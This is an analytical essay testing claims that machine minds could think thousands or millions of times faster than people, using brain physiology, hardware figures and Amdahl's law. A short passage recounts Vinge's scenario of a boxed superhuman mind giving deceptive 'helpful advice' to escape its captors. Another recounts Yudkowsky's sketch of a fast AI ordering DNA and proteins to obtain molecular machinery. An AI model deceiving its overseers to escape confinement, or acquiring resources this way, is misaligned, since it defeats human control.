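Several readers objected that the brain's energy budget is irrelevant to a builder who can buy electricity. One, Vaniver, pointed out that birds may use less energy per mile than jet aircraft, but jets are much faster. Another, commenting on *Brain Efficiency*, said that paying 2,000 dollars a year to power each human-level AI would be "nothing". Drexler's example supports them, since four dollars of electricity for a year of engineering is tiny compared with an engineer's salary.

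The commenter habryka made the same objection to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, arguing that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and run it on the output of a power station. Cannell replied that a typical station produces about one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million graphics processors, while Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 high-end ones a year. That was a limit on chip supply in 2023 and is weak evidence of how fast a mind could eventually run. Cannell added that with hardware as efficient as the brain, the same gigawatt could support 100 million minds at human speed. Alternatively, it could run about 66 of Drexler's machines at a million times human speed.

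Cannell largely accepted the point about energy, writing that it is not an especially tight constraint on the first human-level systems, though he thinks it will be one on superintelligence. He also expects AI to become much smarter than people mainly because it "will run faster using much more power". His example was the training of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, which by his estimate took in more than 100 human lifetimes of experience in about three months. He called this a 10,000-fold speedup but noted that it applied only to training. This is a gain in throughput, because a model can process many passages of text at once during training.

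A power station could supply enough energy for a factory-sized brain, but the brain's size would still limit its speed. It would be easier to cool, with its heat spread over a much larger area, but its signals would have further to go. At Drexler's signal speed, crossing a factory 100 metres wide takes a millionth of a second, a thousand times longer than crossing ten centimetres. If each neural step had to wait for a signal from the far side, the machine would think only about a thousand times faster than a person. To make it a million times faster, its builder would have to fit it into a space about as big as a brain, and then either remove about ten megawatts of heat from that space or find parts that need far less energy than synapses.

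## What Vinge and Yudkowsky said a mind a million times faster could do (1993–2008)

Drexler arrived at a million-fold speedup by comparing switches and wires. In the 1990s other writers began to assume that speed and ask what a mind that fast could do. None of them estimated how much of its time such a mind would spend waiting for the slower world, although the practical value of the speed depends mostly on that.

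### Vinge's prisoner and Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of forecasting would fail beyond it. Part of his argument was about speed. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. Vinge expected that machines able to run such trials even faster would speed up progress as radically again.

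Vinge used the figure of a million when he discussed confinement. Drexler had suggested that people could lock up a superhuman machine and examine its results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who thought a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

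The prisoner could spend five years planning an escape while only 158 seconds passed for the masters. Talking with them would be slow, because at 150 words a minute a master takes four seconds to say a ten-word sentence, which is 46 days to the prisoner. If the prisoner's advice filled a 300-word page, the masters would need two minutes to hear it read aloud, or nearly four of the prisoner's years.

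Vinge introduced the million with the word "say" and did not calculate it. He also reported that experts disagreed widely about hardware at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of highly parallel computers. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people assumed, in which case, Vinge wrote, computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. These estimates concern throughput. A computer with too little throughput might still run a human-level mind slowly, and Vinge mentioned an artificial being that was "literally slow", though he thought the idea far-fetched.

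Vinge called a mind of human quality that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would involve more than a higher clock speed, but he found it hard to say what. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million-fold speedup, the experiment would take less than nine hours. He evidently expected the answer to be no, although he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would lead to better guesses.

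The dog example shows that speed can't supply an ability a mind lacks. It is weaker evidence about a fast human mind, because people do solve hard problems given enough time, and a thousand years of human work has produced a great deal of insight. Vinge also thought that such a weakly superhuman mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a million times human speed, three weeks is about 57,000 subjective years, more than ten times the length of recorded history, so the mind could still do a lot of thinking before it burned out.

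### Minsky's "hence"

A year later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the million-fold claim in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an article in Scientific American. He wrote that events in computer chips already happen "millions of times faster than those in brain cells", and concluded from this that people could design machines to think a million times faster than they do. To such a machine, half a minute might seem like a year, and an hour like a lifetime. Both conversions are right, and the hour comes to 114 subjective years, almost exactly the 115 that Minsky gave as the limit of the human lifespan.

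The inference is less secure. Minsky's component speed ratio is a few million and his speedup is one million, so the speedup formula leaves only a few chip events for combining a neuron's thousand or so inputs. Minsky expected nanotechnology to provide computers as small as synapses, so he probably had in mind hardware like Drexler's, with a separate device for every connection, rather than the 1994 chips whose speed he cited.

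Minsky wanted the speed mainly for learning. "Everything takes us too long to learn because our brains are so terribly slow," he wrote. He relied on a review by Thomas Landauer, of Bell Communications Research, of experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took memory tests. None of them learned more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, a person studying twelve hours a day would need about four years to memorise the works of Shakespeare, about 130 million bits, while a mind that learned a million times faster would need 65 seconds.

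Learning from text is a good use for a fast mind because the text already exists and requires no new experiments. The mind would take in two million bits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection can deliver.

### Yudkowsky's argument from physics

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued for the million-fold figure by comparing the brain with physical limits rather than with existing chips.

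The fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres a second. Light travels two million times faster, at 300 million metres a second. Each operation at a synapse gives off about 15,000 attojoules of heat (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). That is five million times the Landauer limit, the minimum heat given off by erasing one bit, which is 0.003 attojoules at room temperature. Yudkowsky concluded that it is physically possible to build a brain that runs a million times faster than a human one without shrinking it, cooling it, or using reversible or quantum computing.

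Signal speeds allow a millionfold speedup, though signals in real wires travel slower than light in empty space. At a third of light speed, the figure Drexler used, they would travel about 670,000 times faster than in the fastest axons, a little short of a million. But neurons also spend time on things other than sending signals down their fastest fibres. If a neural step lasts 5 milliseconds, a machine a million times faster has 5 nanoseconds for each step, and a signal at a third of light speed crosses ten centimetres in one nanosecond.

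The energy figures also leave room for a millionfold speedup, though less than a factor of five million suggests. A machine running a million times faster than the brain on the same power would have 0.015 attojoules for each synaptic operation, enough to erase five bits. The digital multiplication that DaemonicSigil later proposed in the dispute with Cannell needs at least 0.05 attojoules, so a machine built that way would use more than three times the brain's power at that speed.

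Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports his claim that no law of physics forbids such a brain. It does not show how a machine could combine a thousand inputs and produce an output in the remaining four nanoseconds, or eight cycles of a 2 GHz chip. Minsky would need to explain this to support his phrase "could design," but Yudkowsky claimed only that such a brain was "physically possible."

Yudkowsky made a small arithmetic error. He equated a subjective year with 31 seconds of physical time, and a physical week with 19,500 subjective years. A subjective year is closer to 31.56 seconds, which makes a week about 19,200 years. He seems to have rounded the seconds down before dividing, since the 604,800 seconds in a week divided by 31 gives 19,510. The error is less than 2 per cent and does not affect the rest of his argument.

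Yudkowsky warned against inferring the speed of a finished AI from the pace of AI research, which he compared to confusing the pace of physics research with the pace of a nuclear reaction. Physicists took years to build the first nuclear reactor, under a Chicago stadium in 1942, but once Enrico Fermi's team started it, its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

### Thinking and waiting

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, accepts that machines smarter than people are probably possible, but doubts that they would transform the world quickly. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Researchers have to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months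 or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which grow and age at their normal speed.

A mind running a million times faster than a person would wait 2,700 subjective years for a one-day experiment. The same problem appears in Yudkowsky's chapter, where he sketches how a fast mind might obtain molecular machinery within about a week by ordering custom DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories. Some laboratories promised results in 72 hours, or 8,200 subjective years. Almost all of the week goes to chemistry and deliveries rather than thinking.

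Amdahl's law gives the cost of such waiting. The computer designer Gene Amdahl used the reasoning behind it in 1967 to show that extra processors do little for a program if much of it has to run in sequence. Let *w* be the share of a job that a person spends waiting for something outside the mind, and let *s* be the thinking speedup. If a person needs one unit of time for the whole job, a fast mind still waits for *w* and gets through the thinking in (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*. Dividing the person's time by the fast mind's time gives

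total speedup = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

Suppose a person spends a tenth of a job waiting, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. A mind that thinks 15 times faster than a person, about the rate of a language model writing 50 tokens a second, finishes the job 6.25 times faster. A mind that thinks a million times faster finishes just under 10 times faster. The second mind thinks about 67,000 times faster than the first but finishes only 1.6 times faster.

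| Share of the job spent waiting | Total speedup, thinking 15 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 6.25 | 9.9 | just under 10 |
| 1% | 13 | 91 | just under 100 |
| 0.01% | 15 | 909 | 9,901 |
| one millionth | 15 | 999 | 500,000 |

The total speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ *w*, however fast the mind is. A project that takes a person a year belongs in the bottom row only if at most 32 seconds of it are spent waiting.

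Yudkowsky's reactor behaves similarly. He writes that a hundred splitting uranium atoms release 242 neutrons within a ten-thousandth of a second and another 1.58, on average, about ten seconds later. The late neutrons are less than 1 per cent of the total, but they lengthen the average neutron generation from a ten-thousandth of a second to about a tenth. The reactor's intensity therefore doubled in two minutes instead of about a tenth of a second, which was slow enough for Fermi to control it by hand.

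Kelly gave no figure for the share of time spent waiting, which researchers have since measured for AI agents. The share varies with the kind of work. Research on ageing and particle physics, his own examples, involves a great deal of waiting, while mathematics involves very little. His objection therefore limits how quickly a fast mind could make progress in medicine much more than how quickly it could prove theorems.

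### Faster experiments and fewer of them

Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection, calling it a failure of imagination to assume that a fast mind can change the world only as fast as human hands do. No law of nature requires a physical action to take seconds, and molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less. In 1992 Drexler had analysed tiny mechanical arms, called molecular manipulators, that would perform more than a million operations a second. To a mind running a million times faster than a person, such an arm would seem to make about one movement a second, a comfortable working pace.

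In terms of Amdahl's law, fast manipulators would reduce *w*, mainly in chemistry, materials and electronics, where the things under study are quick and a person waits mostly for the apparatus. A cell that takes a day to divide would still take a day. Drexler's arms also existed only as designs, so a fast mind would first have to get them built with ordinary laboratory equipment at ordinary speed. Yudkowsky recognised this and compared the mind's position to that of a human civilisation shut in a box, able to act only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. He argued that such a civilisation would devote its ingenuity to finding the shortest route to faster arms.

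A fast mind could also manage with fewer experiments. The limit calculated above with Amdahl's law applies if it runs the same experiments a person would. People often run an experiment because it is easier than working out the answer, but a mind with thousands of years to think between results could work out more answers in advance. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a job and careful planning makes half of them unnecessary, the limit on the total speedup rises from 10 to 20. If planning removes nine out of ten, the limit rises to 100.

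Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* illustrates how much careful readers might learn from very little data. People receive a signal from space at one bit a second. After about five hours they notice that it almost repeats from the 16,385th bit. They divide it into groups of 32 bits and find that each group closely resembles the next one and the one 512 places later, as neighbouring points in a picture would. They then see that the resemblance is stronger in one direction than in the other, which an ordinary picture would not explain. By then they have received about 18,000 bits, roughly a page of text.

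The story is fiction, and its author chose a message with a pattern for readers to find. Still, it makes a fair case that more thought can get more out of existing data. Kelly claims that the decisive observations about ageing are missing, and analysis can't supply observations that nobody has made. How far thought can replace experiment is still unsettled. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* summarize Kelly's view as saying that slower processes would be a bottleneck, then list the main limits on progress with much faster thought as a subject for further research.

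### A year in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen approached the problem through a sealed room from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people in the room live through a year while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speedup. Gwern looks for uses for the room and finds surprisingly few.

The occupants can't leave, send a message or fetch a missing part until the year is over. A researcher whose laptop fails on the second day loses the year. Research also depends on colleagues who notice mistakes, and isolated groups easily follow a wrong idea for months. The occupants age normally, so anyone who used the chamber to earn a dozen doctorates would be middle-aged by the end. Gwern thinks it would suit people in a race, such as programmers with a backlog or hedge fund analysts who want to be first with a result.

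Amdahl's law would limit even those users. Programmers could finish a year's work in a day, but others would still have to test it in real conditions, review it and send it to customers. If that takes 30 days, a project that used to take 395 days takes 31. The whole project goes about 13 times faster, although the programming goes 365 times faster.

Gwern then argues that a brain emulation would avoid most of these drawbacks. It could stay in contact with the outside world, even if replies came slowly. Power stations and chip factories would keep supplying it. It would not age, so it would have time for the dozen doctorates, and its makers could alter it in ways they could not alter a person. It could work on one thing while waiting for another.

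A mind that switches between a hundred projects in this way wastes little time, but each project still has to wait for its own experiments. The chamber has one advantage over the emulation, because it speeds up everything inside it, including wine, cheese and laboratory animals. Gwern suggests using it to study ageing in primates, the kind of research that Kelly says can't be hurried.

Gwern also applies Amdahl's law to people who work with fast software. As their tools improve, their own thinking takes up a growing share of the working time. If human thinking takes up a tenth of the time on a job, perfect tools can make the job at most ten times faster. Any further gain has to come from speeding up or replacing the people, so a fast mind would be valuable even if specialised programs beat it at every narrower task.

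### Slow computers

Cannell added that even a mind with no need of laboratories would have difficulty moving data between its own parts. He imagined an artificial cortex made of memristors, electronic parts that store a connection strength and apply it in the same place, as a synapse does. He assumed about 100 trillion of them, costing some $200,000, and guessed that the whole machine might use a megawatt, a tenth of what he later calculated for such a speed. He estimated the brain's internal traffic at 100 billion bits a second, and the machine's wiring would have to carry a million times that, or 100 quadrillion bits a second.

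A companion essay, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, explains the speed by saying that brain-like circuits could complete a thought in about a thousand clock cycles, at billions of cycles a second. On a 2 GHz chip, a thousand cycles take half a millionth of a second, which is a millionth of the half-second a person takes to recognise a picture. The connectionists counted a hundred neural steps in that recognition, so Cannell too was allowing ten cycles per step.

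A mind that fast would find ordinary computers almost useless, because they run on the same kind of electronics as the mind and would not speed up with it. A gigahertz workstation would seem to run at a kilohertz, and compiling a simple program, which takes half a minute, would feel like a year. No graphics chip could draw the 60 million frames a second needed for smooth motion, so Cannell put the mind in a dark room with a text terminal. An internet connection of several gigabits a second would feel like an early 1990s modem, and a web page that loads in one second would seem to take eleven and a half days. Even at the speed of light, a message needs 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, or about 19 subjective hours.

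The slow connection would limit reading and writing least. Cannell's hypothetical mind could still absorb much of the world's written knowledge, and by writing one book per subjective year, it would finish one every half-minute, or about a million per calendar year.

Slow computers would limit how much a faster mind could speed up programming. If a programmer thinks for an hour and then compiles for 30 seconds, compiling takes less than 1 per cent of the time. Yet thinking a million times faster would make the whole cycle only about 121 times faster, because compiling would still take 30 seconds. Readers of Cannell's essay replied that whoever could build the artificial cortex could also build very parallel computers, and that the mind could keep many workstations busy at once, like a large team of programmers with almost no need for meetings. Working in parallel would help with a big project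 made of separate parts, but it would not shorten a chain of corrections in which each one depends on the result of the last.

The mind could skip some of those compilations by checking its code in its head, which would take almost no outside time at its speed. During the rest, Gwern's emulation can avoid boredom by slowing itself down to human speed whenever it has nothing to do. The half-minute wait would then feel like half a minute, but the program wouldn't be ready any sooner.

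## Neurons against transistors in two books on superintelligence (2014 and 2025)

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that electronic components were ten million times faster than neurons, but he did not calculate a thinking speed from that ratio. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divided the same ratio by an allowance for overhead and concluded that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Their figure is a hundredth of the million-fold prediction, but readers still argued over how many transistor operations it takes to do the work of one spike.

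### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the first as one that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* describe a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds working together, so its advantage is throughput rather than serial speed. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the work they can do.

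Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes this passage. The figures are about right if the emulation never rests. At 10,000 times, three seconds give it 8.3 hours of thinking time, and a four-hour afternoon gives it 4.6 years. At a million times, an eight-hour day gives it 913 years.

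Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, and says that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's would watch it fall for several hours. That is too long, because a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes of subjective time. It would have to drop from nearly six metres to fall for three subjective hours.

Bostrom simply supposes both speedups. The component speeds come from elsewhere in the book, in a list of ten advantages of digital minds that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz. The list also includes larger memories, easy copying and parts that don't tire. Bostrom adds that the brain's computing power still compares well with digital computers', so he evidently did not think computers were already ten million times ahead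 overall.

He infers from the slowness of neurons that brains are limited in the kind of work they can do. Like the connectionists, he reasons that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. But many important algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts. He thinks a mind would do many tasks far more efficiently if it combined the brain's pattern matching with fast serial processing. In long division, for example, a person works slowly from digit to digit, while a machine with a brain-like network could pass the numbers to an ordinary processor and have the answer in less than a millionth of a second. Such a machine would benefit greatly from a 2 GHz processor even if its brain-like part ran no faster than a human brain.

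Bostrom also uses signal speed to estimate how big a mind could be. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. If a signal must travel between any two parts of a system and back within 10 milliseconds, he calculates that a brain could be at most about 0.11 cubic metres, or a ball 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A signal would take as long to cross a machine that large as to cross the 60-centimetre brain, so any thought that required signals to cross the machine would be no faster.

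### How often neurons fire

Bostrom's 200 spikes a second is neither the maximum rate for human neurons nor a typical one. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) tested 92 fast-spiking neurons, a type that inhibits other cells, in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They passed increasingly strong currents into each neuron, half a second at a time, until its spikes became too small to count. The neurons' top rates averaged 338 spikes a second over the half-second. The shortest gaps between spikes corresponded to 453 a second on average, and to 856 in the fastest cell. Most of the patients had epilepsy, but cells from the two without it gave similar results. These are upper limits for one fast type of cell under a strong artificial current, so they are a poor guide to ordinary activity.

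The average neuron fires far less often. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Part of the evidence is a calculation by a researcher named Lennie, based on the brain's energy supply and described in AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015). Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and brain scans suggest that the cortex uses about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> ATP molecules a minute. Lennie estimated that spikes account for 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> of these, about 11 per cent, and that each spike uses 2.2 billion. That is enough energy for about 3 billion spikes a second across the cortex's 19 billion neurons, an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or about one every six seconds.

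Lennie's figure for the energy each spike uses is doubtful, because he scaled it up from estimates for rats. Other researchers think that spikes and related signalling use a much larger share of the energy, between 47 and 80 per cent. But even if they used all of it, the average firing rate would rise only to about 1.4 spikes a second.

Electrode recordings show higher rates, from about 3 to 18 spikes a second in visual areas of cats and macaques. But electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which AI Impacts estimates make up about 90 per cent of the total. Dividing by ten to correct for this gives 0.3 to 1.8 spikes a second. This correction is as rough as the energy calculation, so together they support only a rough average of around one spike a second or less.

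A 2 GHz chip is 12.5 billion times faster than a neuron that fires 0.16 times a second. This ratio is more than a thousand times Bostrom's, but it doesn't make a stronger case for fast machine minds, because neither the brain nor the chip has changed. If a 2 GHz machine recognises a picture in 5 milliseconds, or ten million clock cycles, and a person needs half a second, the machine is 100 times faster. The speedup formula gives that answer for any firing rate.

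| Firing rate used | Component speed ratio | Firing intervals in half a second | Clock cycles per interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 856 a second (fastest cell, Wang and colleagues) | 2.3 million | 428 | 23,400 | 100 |
| 200 a second (Bostrom) | 10 million | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 2 a second (top of AI Impacts' range) | 1 billion | 1 | 10 million | 100 |
| 0.16 a second (Lennie) | 12.5 billion | 0.08 | 125 million | 100 |

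A lower firing rate raises the ratio, but it also makes each interval longer. More of the thought then takes place within each interval, so the machine has more work to do in each one and the overhead rises too. Anyone who uses the average rate but still allows only ten cycles of overhead is assuming that ten cycles can do six seconds of a brain's work.

The interval between spikes is also a poor measure of how long a neural step takes. If the average cortical neuron fires 0.08 times in the half second a person takes to recognise a picture, more than nine in ten neurons stay silent throughout. Recognition depends on the few that do fire, each of which affects the next within milliseconds. The time from a neuron's input to its output, which the connectionists put at a few milliseconds, limits the speed of thought.

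A low average firing rate reduces the throughput a machine needs to imitate a brain, but does not shorten the chain of steps in a thought. A program that does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives has about 600 times less to do at 0.16 spikes a second than at the 100 a second that the Churchlands assumed.

### How fast signals travel in the brain

Bostrom's upper limit for axons, 120 metres a second, is close to the highest speeds in the brain. BioNumbers' *Conduction velocities of impulse between corticospinal tract and brainstem* lists speeds of up to 110 metres a second for monkey neurons that send signals from the cortex towards the spinal cord. The fastest of these signals reach the brainstem, about 7 centimetres away, in 0.6 milliseconds.

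Most signals between areas of the human cortex are far slower. Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2022), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, used data from 780 people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains to plan surgery. Doctors sent brief pulses of current into one place and recorded the responses elsewhere. The researchers then fitted a model to about 774,000 responses to separate the travel time along axons from the time the receiving cells took to respond. In patients older than 15, the median speed was 3.9 metres a second and the median delay was 10.2 milliseconds.

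Speeds vary widely around that median. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* estimated speeds from about 3 to 60 metres a second in healthy people. The longer connections were faster, so delays did not grow in proportion to distance. Many such estimates may miss the slowest axons. Electrical recordings tend to pick up fast axons and so understate how common long delays are, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, a study of three human brains and one macaque brain.

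Earlier estimates of signal speed within a single area of cortex were only 0.1 to 0.4 metres a second. Li (2025), in *Conduction velocity of intracortical axons in monkey primary visual cortex*, argues that many of these are too low because they include the time a neuron takes to respond in the travel time. Li reanalysed 156 measurements from three monkeys, in which researchers had stimulated one point in the visual cortex and timed the spikes at another. The median speed was 0.33 metres a second, but most of the points were less than 2 millimetres apart. Signals between points about 3 millimetres apart averaged 1.38 metres a second, and those travelling more than 5 millimetres averaged 3.4. The last figure is uncertain because it is based on only three measurements, but speed still rose with distance when Li left them out.

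Slow axons, unlike low firing rates, strengthen the case for fast machines, because signal travel time is part of the time a thought takes. Drexler assumed that a signal crosses ten centimetres of brain in one millisecond. Lemaréchal and colleagues found a median delay ten times longer, which gives a machine ten times as long to carry the same signal. With that delay, the factory-sized machine could run about 10,000 times faster than a brain, rather than the roughly 1,000 times that Drexler's figure allows.

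The measured delay also supports Bostrom's estimate of a few dozen steps, since half a second fits at most 49 consecutive delays of 10.2 milliseconds. But signals between neighbouring neurons arrive sooner, so not every step takes that long. The machine also has to do the computing at each end of the wire, and how long that would take cannot be inferred from the speed of axons.

### A thousand operations for each spike

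Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike Bostrom, did state an overhead. They write that transistors switch billions of times a second, while unusually fast neurons fire only a hundred times. Taking one billion gives a ratio of ten million, the same as Bostrom's. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike:

speedup = 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

They conclude that modern hardware could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain does, and that better hardware or algorithms could raise that figure. Their allowance of 1,000 cycles is a hundred times the ten behind the million-fold prediction, but far below the roughly 670,000 implied by a language model's writing speed.

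A hundred spikes a second is low for an unusually fast neuron, since the cells that Wang and colleagues tested reached several hundred. The length of a neural step is a better starting point. If a step takes 5 milliseconds, a 1 GHz chip completes five million cycles in that time. At 1,000 cycles per step, the speedup is 5,000, half the book's figure.

Some readers took the passage as a description of existing machines. A reviewer in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, compared transistors with neurons and concluded that "the machines already think orders of magnitude faster than we do". But Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, that they were estimating what is physically possible, using modern transistors as a lower bound. They were not predicting how many operations it takes to simulate a biological neuron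 in full.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a simple model in which each neuron is either firing or silent. Transistors could store the whole brain's firing pattern, and hard-wired circuits could turn each pattern into the next at the full speed of transistors. They concede that this model is probably too crude to do a brain's work, because spikes rise and fall at different speeds, and that hard-wired rules could not learn. They therefore allow hundreds of transistors to represent each neuron's state, and suppose that these must change 1,000 times in a row for every spike. This might happen if, for example, 999 interactions along the spike's route each altered its strength in a way that affected the next. They consider 1,000 successive changes per spike a very generous assumption.

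But the allowance covers only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no scientific consensus on how much computation that takes, but would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. If it took another 1,000, the total overhead would be 2,000 and the speedup would be 5,000-fold. If it took 100,000, the speedup would fall to about 99-fold.

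Their guess is reasonable for a neuron that only adds up its inputs. A circuit can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. If each round takes eight clock cycles, and multiplying the inputs by their connection strengths takes another eight, the total is 88 cycles. Real neurons are more complicated, since their inputs arrive at different times and affect one another. A machine that learns also has to update its connections, and Drexler gave each electronic switch its own tiny computer to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how long that would take.

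### The argument on LessWrong

In *Max Harms's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the discussion site LessWrong, Harms quoted the passage and asked what was wrong with it. A critic named EigenGender had called it an "egregious error", expecting a spike to represent far more computation than the book allowed. Another poster had called it "utterly false". Harms replied that extra computation need not make a machine slower. If the extra operations can run side by side, they need more circuits but no more time.

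Harms is right, because the speedup formula includes only cycles that run in sequence. EigenGender's objection therefore concerns the machine's size and cost. The extra work would limit the machine's speed only if much of it had to happen in sequence, and none of the critics showed that it does.

A commenter called Max H defended the passage by arguing that clock rates and firing rates indicate power density, the power a device uses in a given volume. Max H estimated that silicon's power density is about 10,000 times the brain's. On this view, biology keeps the brain running far more slowly than other hardware could run the same processes, so the book's similar figure is no coincidence. The poster who had written "utterly false" then withdrew the objection and called the book's argument "directionally correct".

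Power density is weak evidence of thinking speed, because a device can have a high power density by wasting energy. An electric kettle, which does not think, uses about a hundred times as much power per litre as a brain. The agreement between the two figures of 10,000 also depends on the overhead of 1,000, which Yudkowsky and Soares chose as an illustration.

The poster conceded more than the argument required. The original objection was that AI could run quite a bit faster than people, but that transistor speeds alone don't prove it. That objection still stands, because a proof would also require a figure for overhead, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

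Another commenter rejected the retraction. A transistor does very little, and a floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition, takes many of them. Even by a low estimate, a spike involves one floating-point operation at each of about 1,000 synapses. The commenter therefore thought the work of one spike probably takes well over 1,000 transistor operations and perhaps billions.

Harms answered again that only operations in series matter for speed. Max H suggested that the commenter had misread the book, in which 1,000 is the number of operations in series and each operation may use any number of transistors. An operation is roughly a clock cycle. A floating-point multiplication can take around eight cycles, so several in series fit easily into 1,000 cycles. Max H also thought billions of transistors was far too many. A 16-bit multiplier has about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors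 each, or 20,000 transistors, so a separate multiplier for each of a neuron's 1,000 synapses would take 20 million transistors.

Someone else in the discussion tried the calculation with an existing chip, Nvidia's H100. This commenter assumed 7,000 neurons that all connect to one another and treated one neural step as multiplying two grids of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers. The chip would need about a millisecond, or a million cycles, a thousand times the book's allowance. Someone pointed out in reply that the step multiplies one grid by a single list of 7,000 numbers, which takes 7,000 times less arithmetic. At the same rate, that would be about 140 cycles, which fits within the allowance, but only if the grid's 49 million connection strengths are already next to the circuits that use them.

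The commenter who had rejected the retraction accepted Max H's reading but questioned how many resources a fast mind would need. The commenter argued that a graphics processor takes roughly as many resources as a person and has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons. If each neuron needs many transistors, one fast mind may need a very large cluster of chips. The commenter thought a much higher serial speed could be a big advantage, but doubted that such a mind would necessarily be able to outwit human society.

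Another participant noted that much of the disagreement came from the phrase "modern hardware". The 10,000-fold claim is possible but unproven if the phrase means modern transistors in a machine built for the purpose, and false if it means the AI chips and language models already in use. The defenders had shown that total computation does not by itself limit serial speed, and the critics were right that the passage did not describe any existing machine.

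### The hardware for a 10,000-fold speedup

The computation needed for such a mind may be affordable. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates that 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. The V100, an older Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000, performs up to 10<sup>14</sup>. On that estimate, ten chips would match one brain at human speed, and 100,000 would provide 10,000 times as much computation for about a billion dollars. The report gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, but at 10<sup>21</sup> the same speedup would take 100 billion chips.

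The chips would also have to finish each neural step in a millionth of a second, or 1,000 cycles at 1 GHz. Three to five reads in a row from the A100's second-nearest level of memory would take that long. The cluster would have to fit inside one building, because signals travel only about 100 metres in a millionth of a second.

The chip engineer who answered Erdil avoided these memory delays by giving every connection its own multiplier. In a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the engineer calculated that a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. By the same method, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 177 million times the silicon of one H100.

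That design was meant to achieve a speedup of one to two million and used each multiplier only once per neural step. With 1,000 cycles per step, one multiplier could handle nearly 1,000 connections in turn, which would cut the requirement to roughly 180,000 H100s. Each chip would then handle more than 500 million connections, whose strengths take up about a gigabyte at two bytes each. The chip would have to store these strengths beside its multipliers, because fetching them from separate memory would require reading a gigabyte every millionth of a second.

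## Fast brain emulations, forecast and measured

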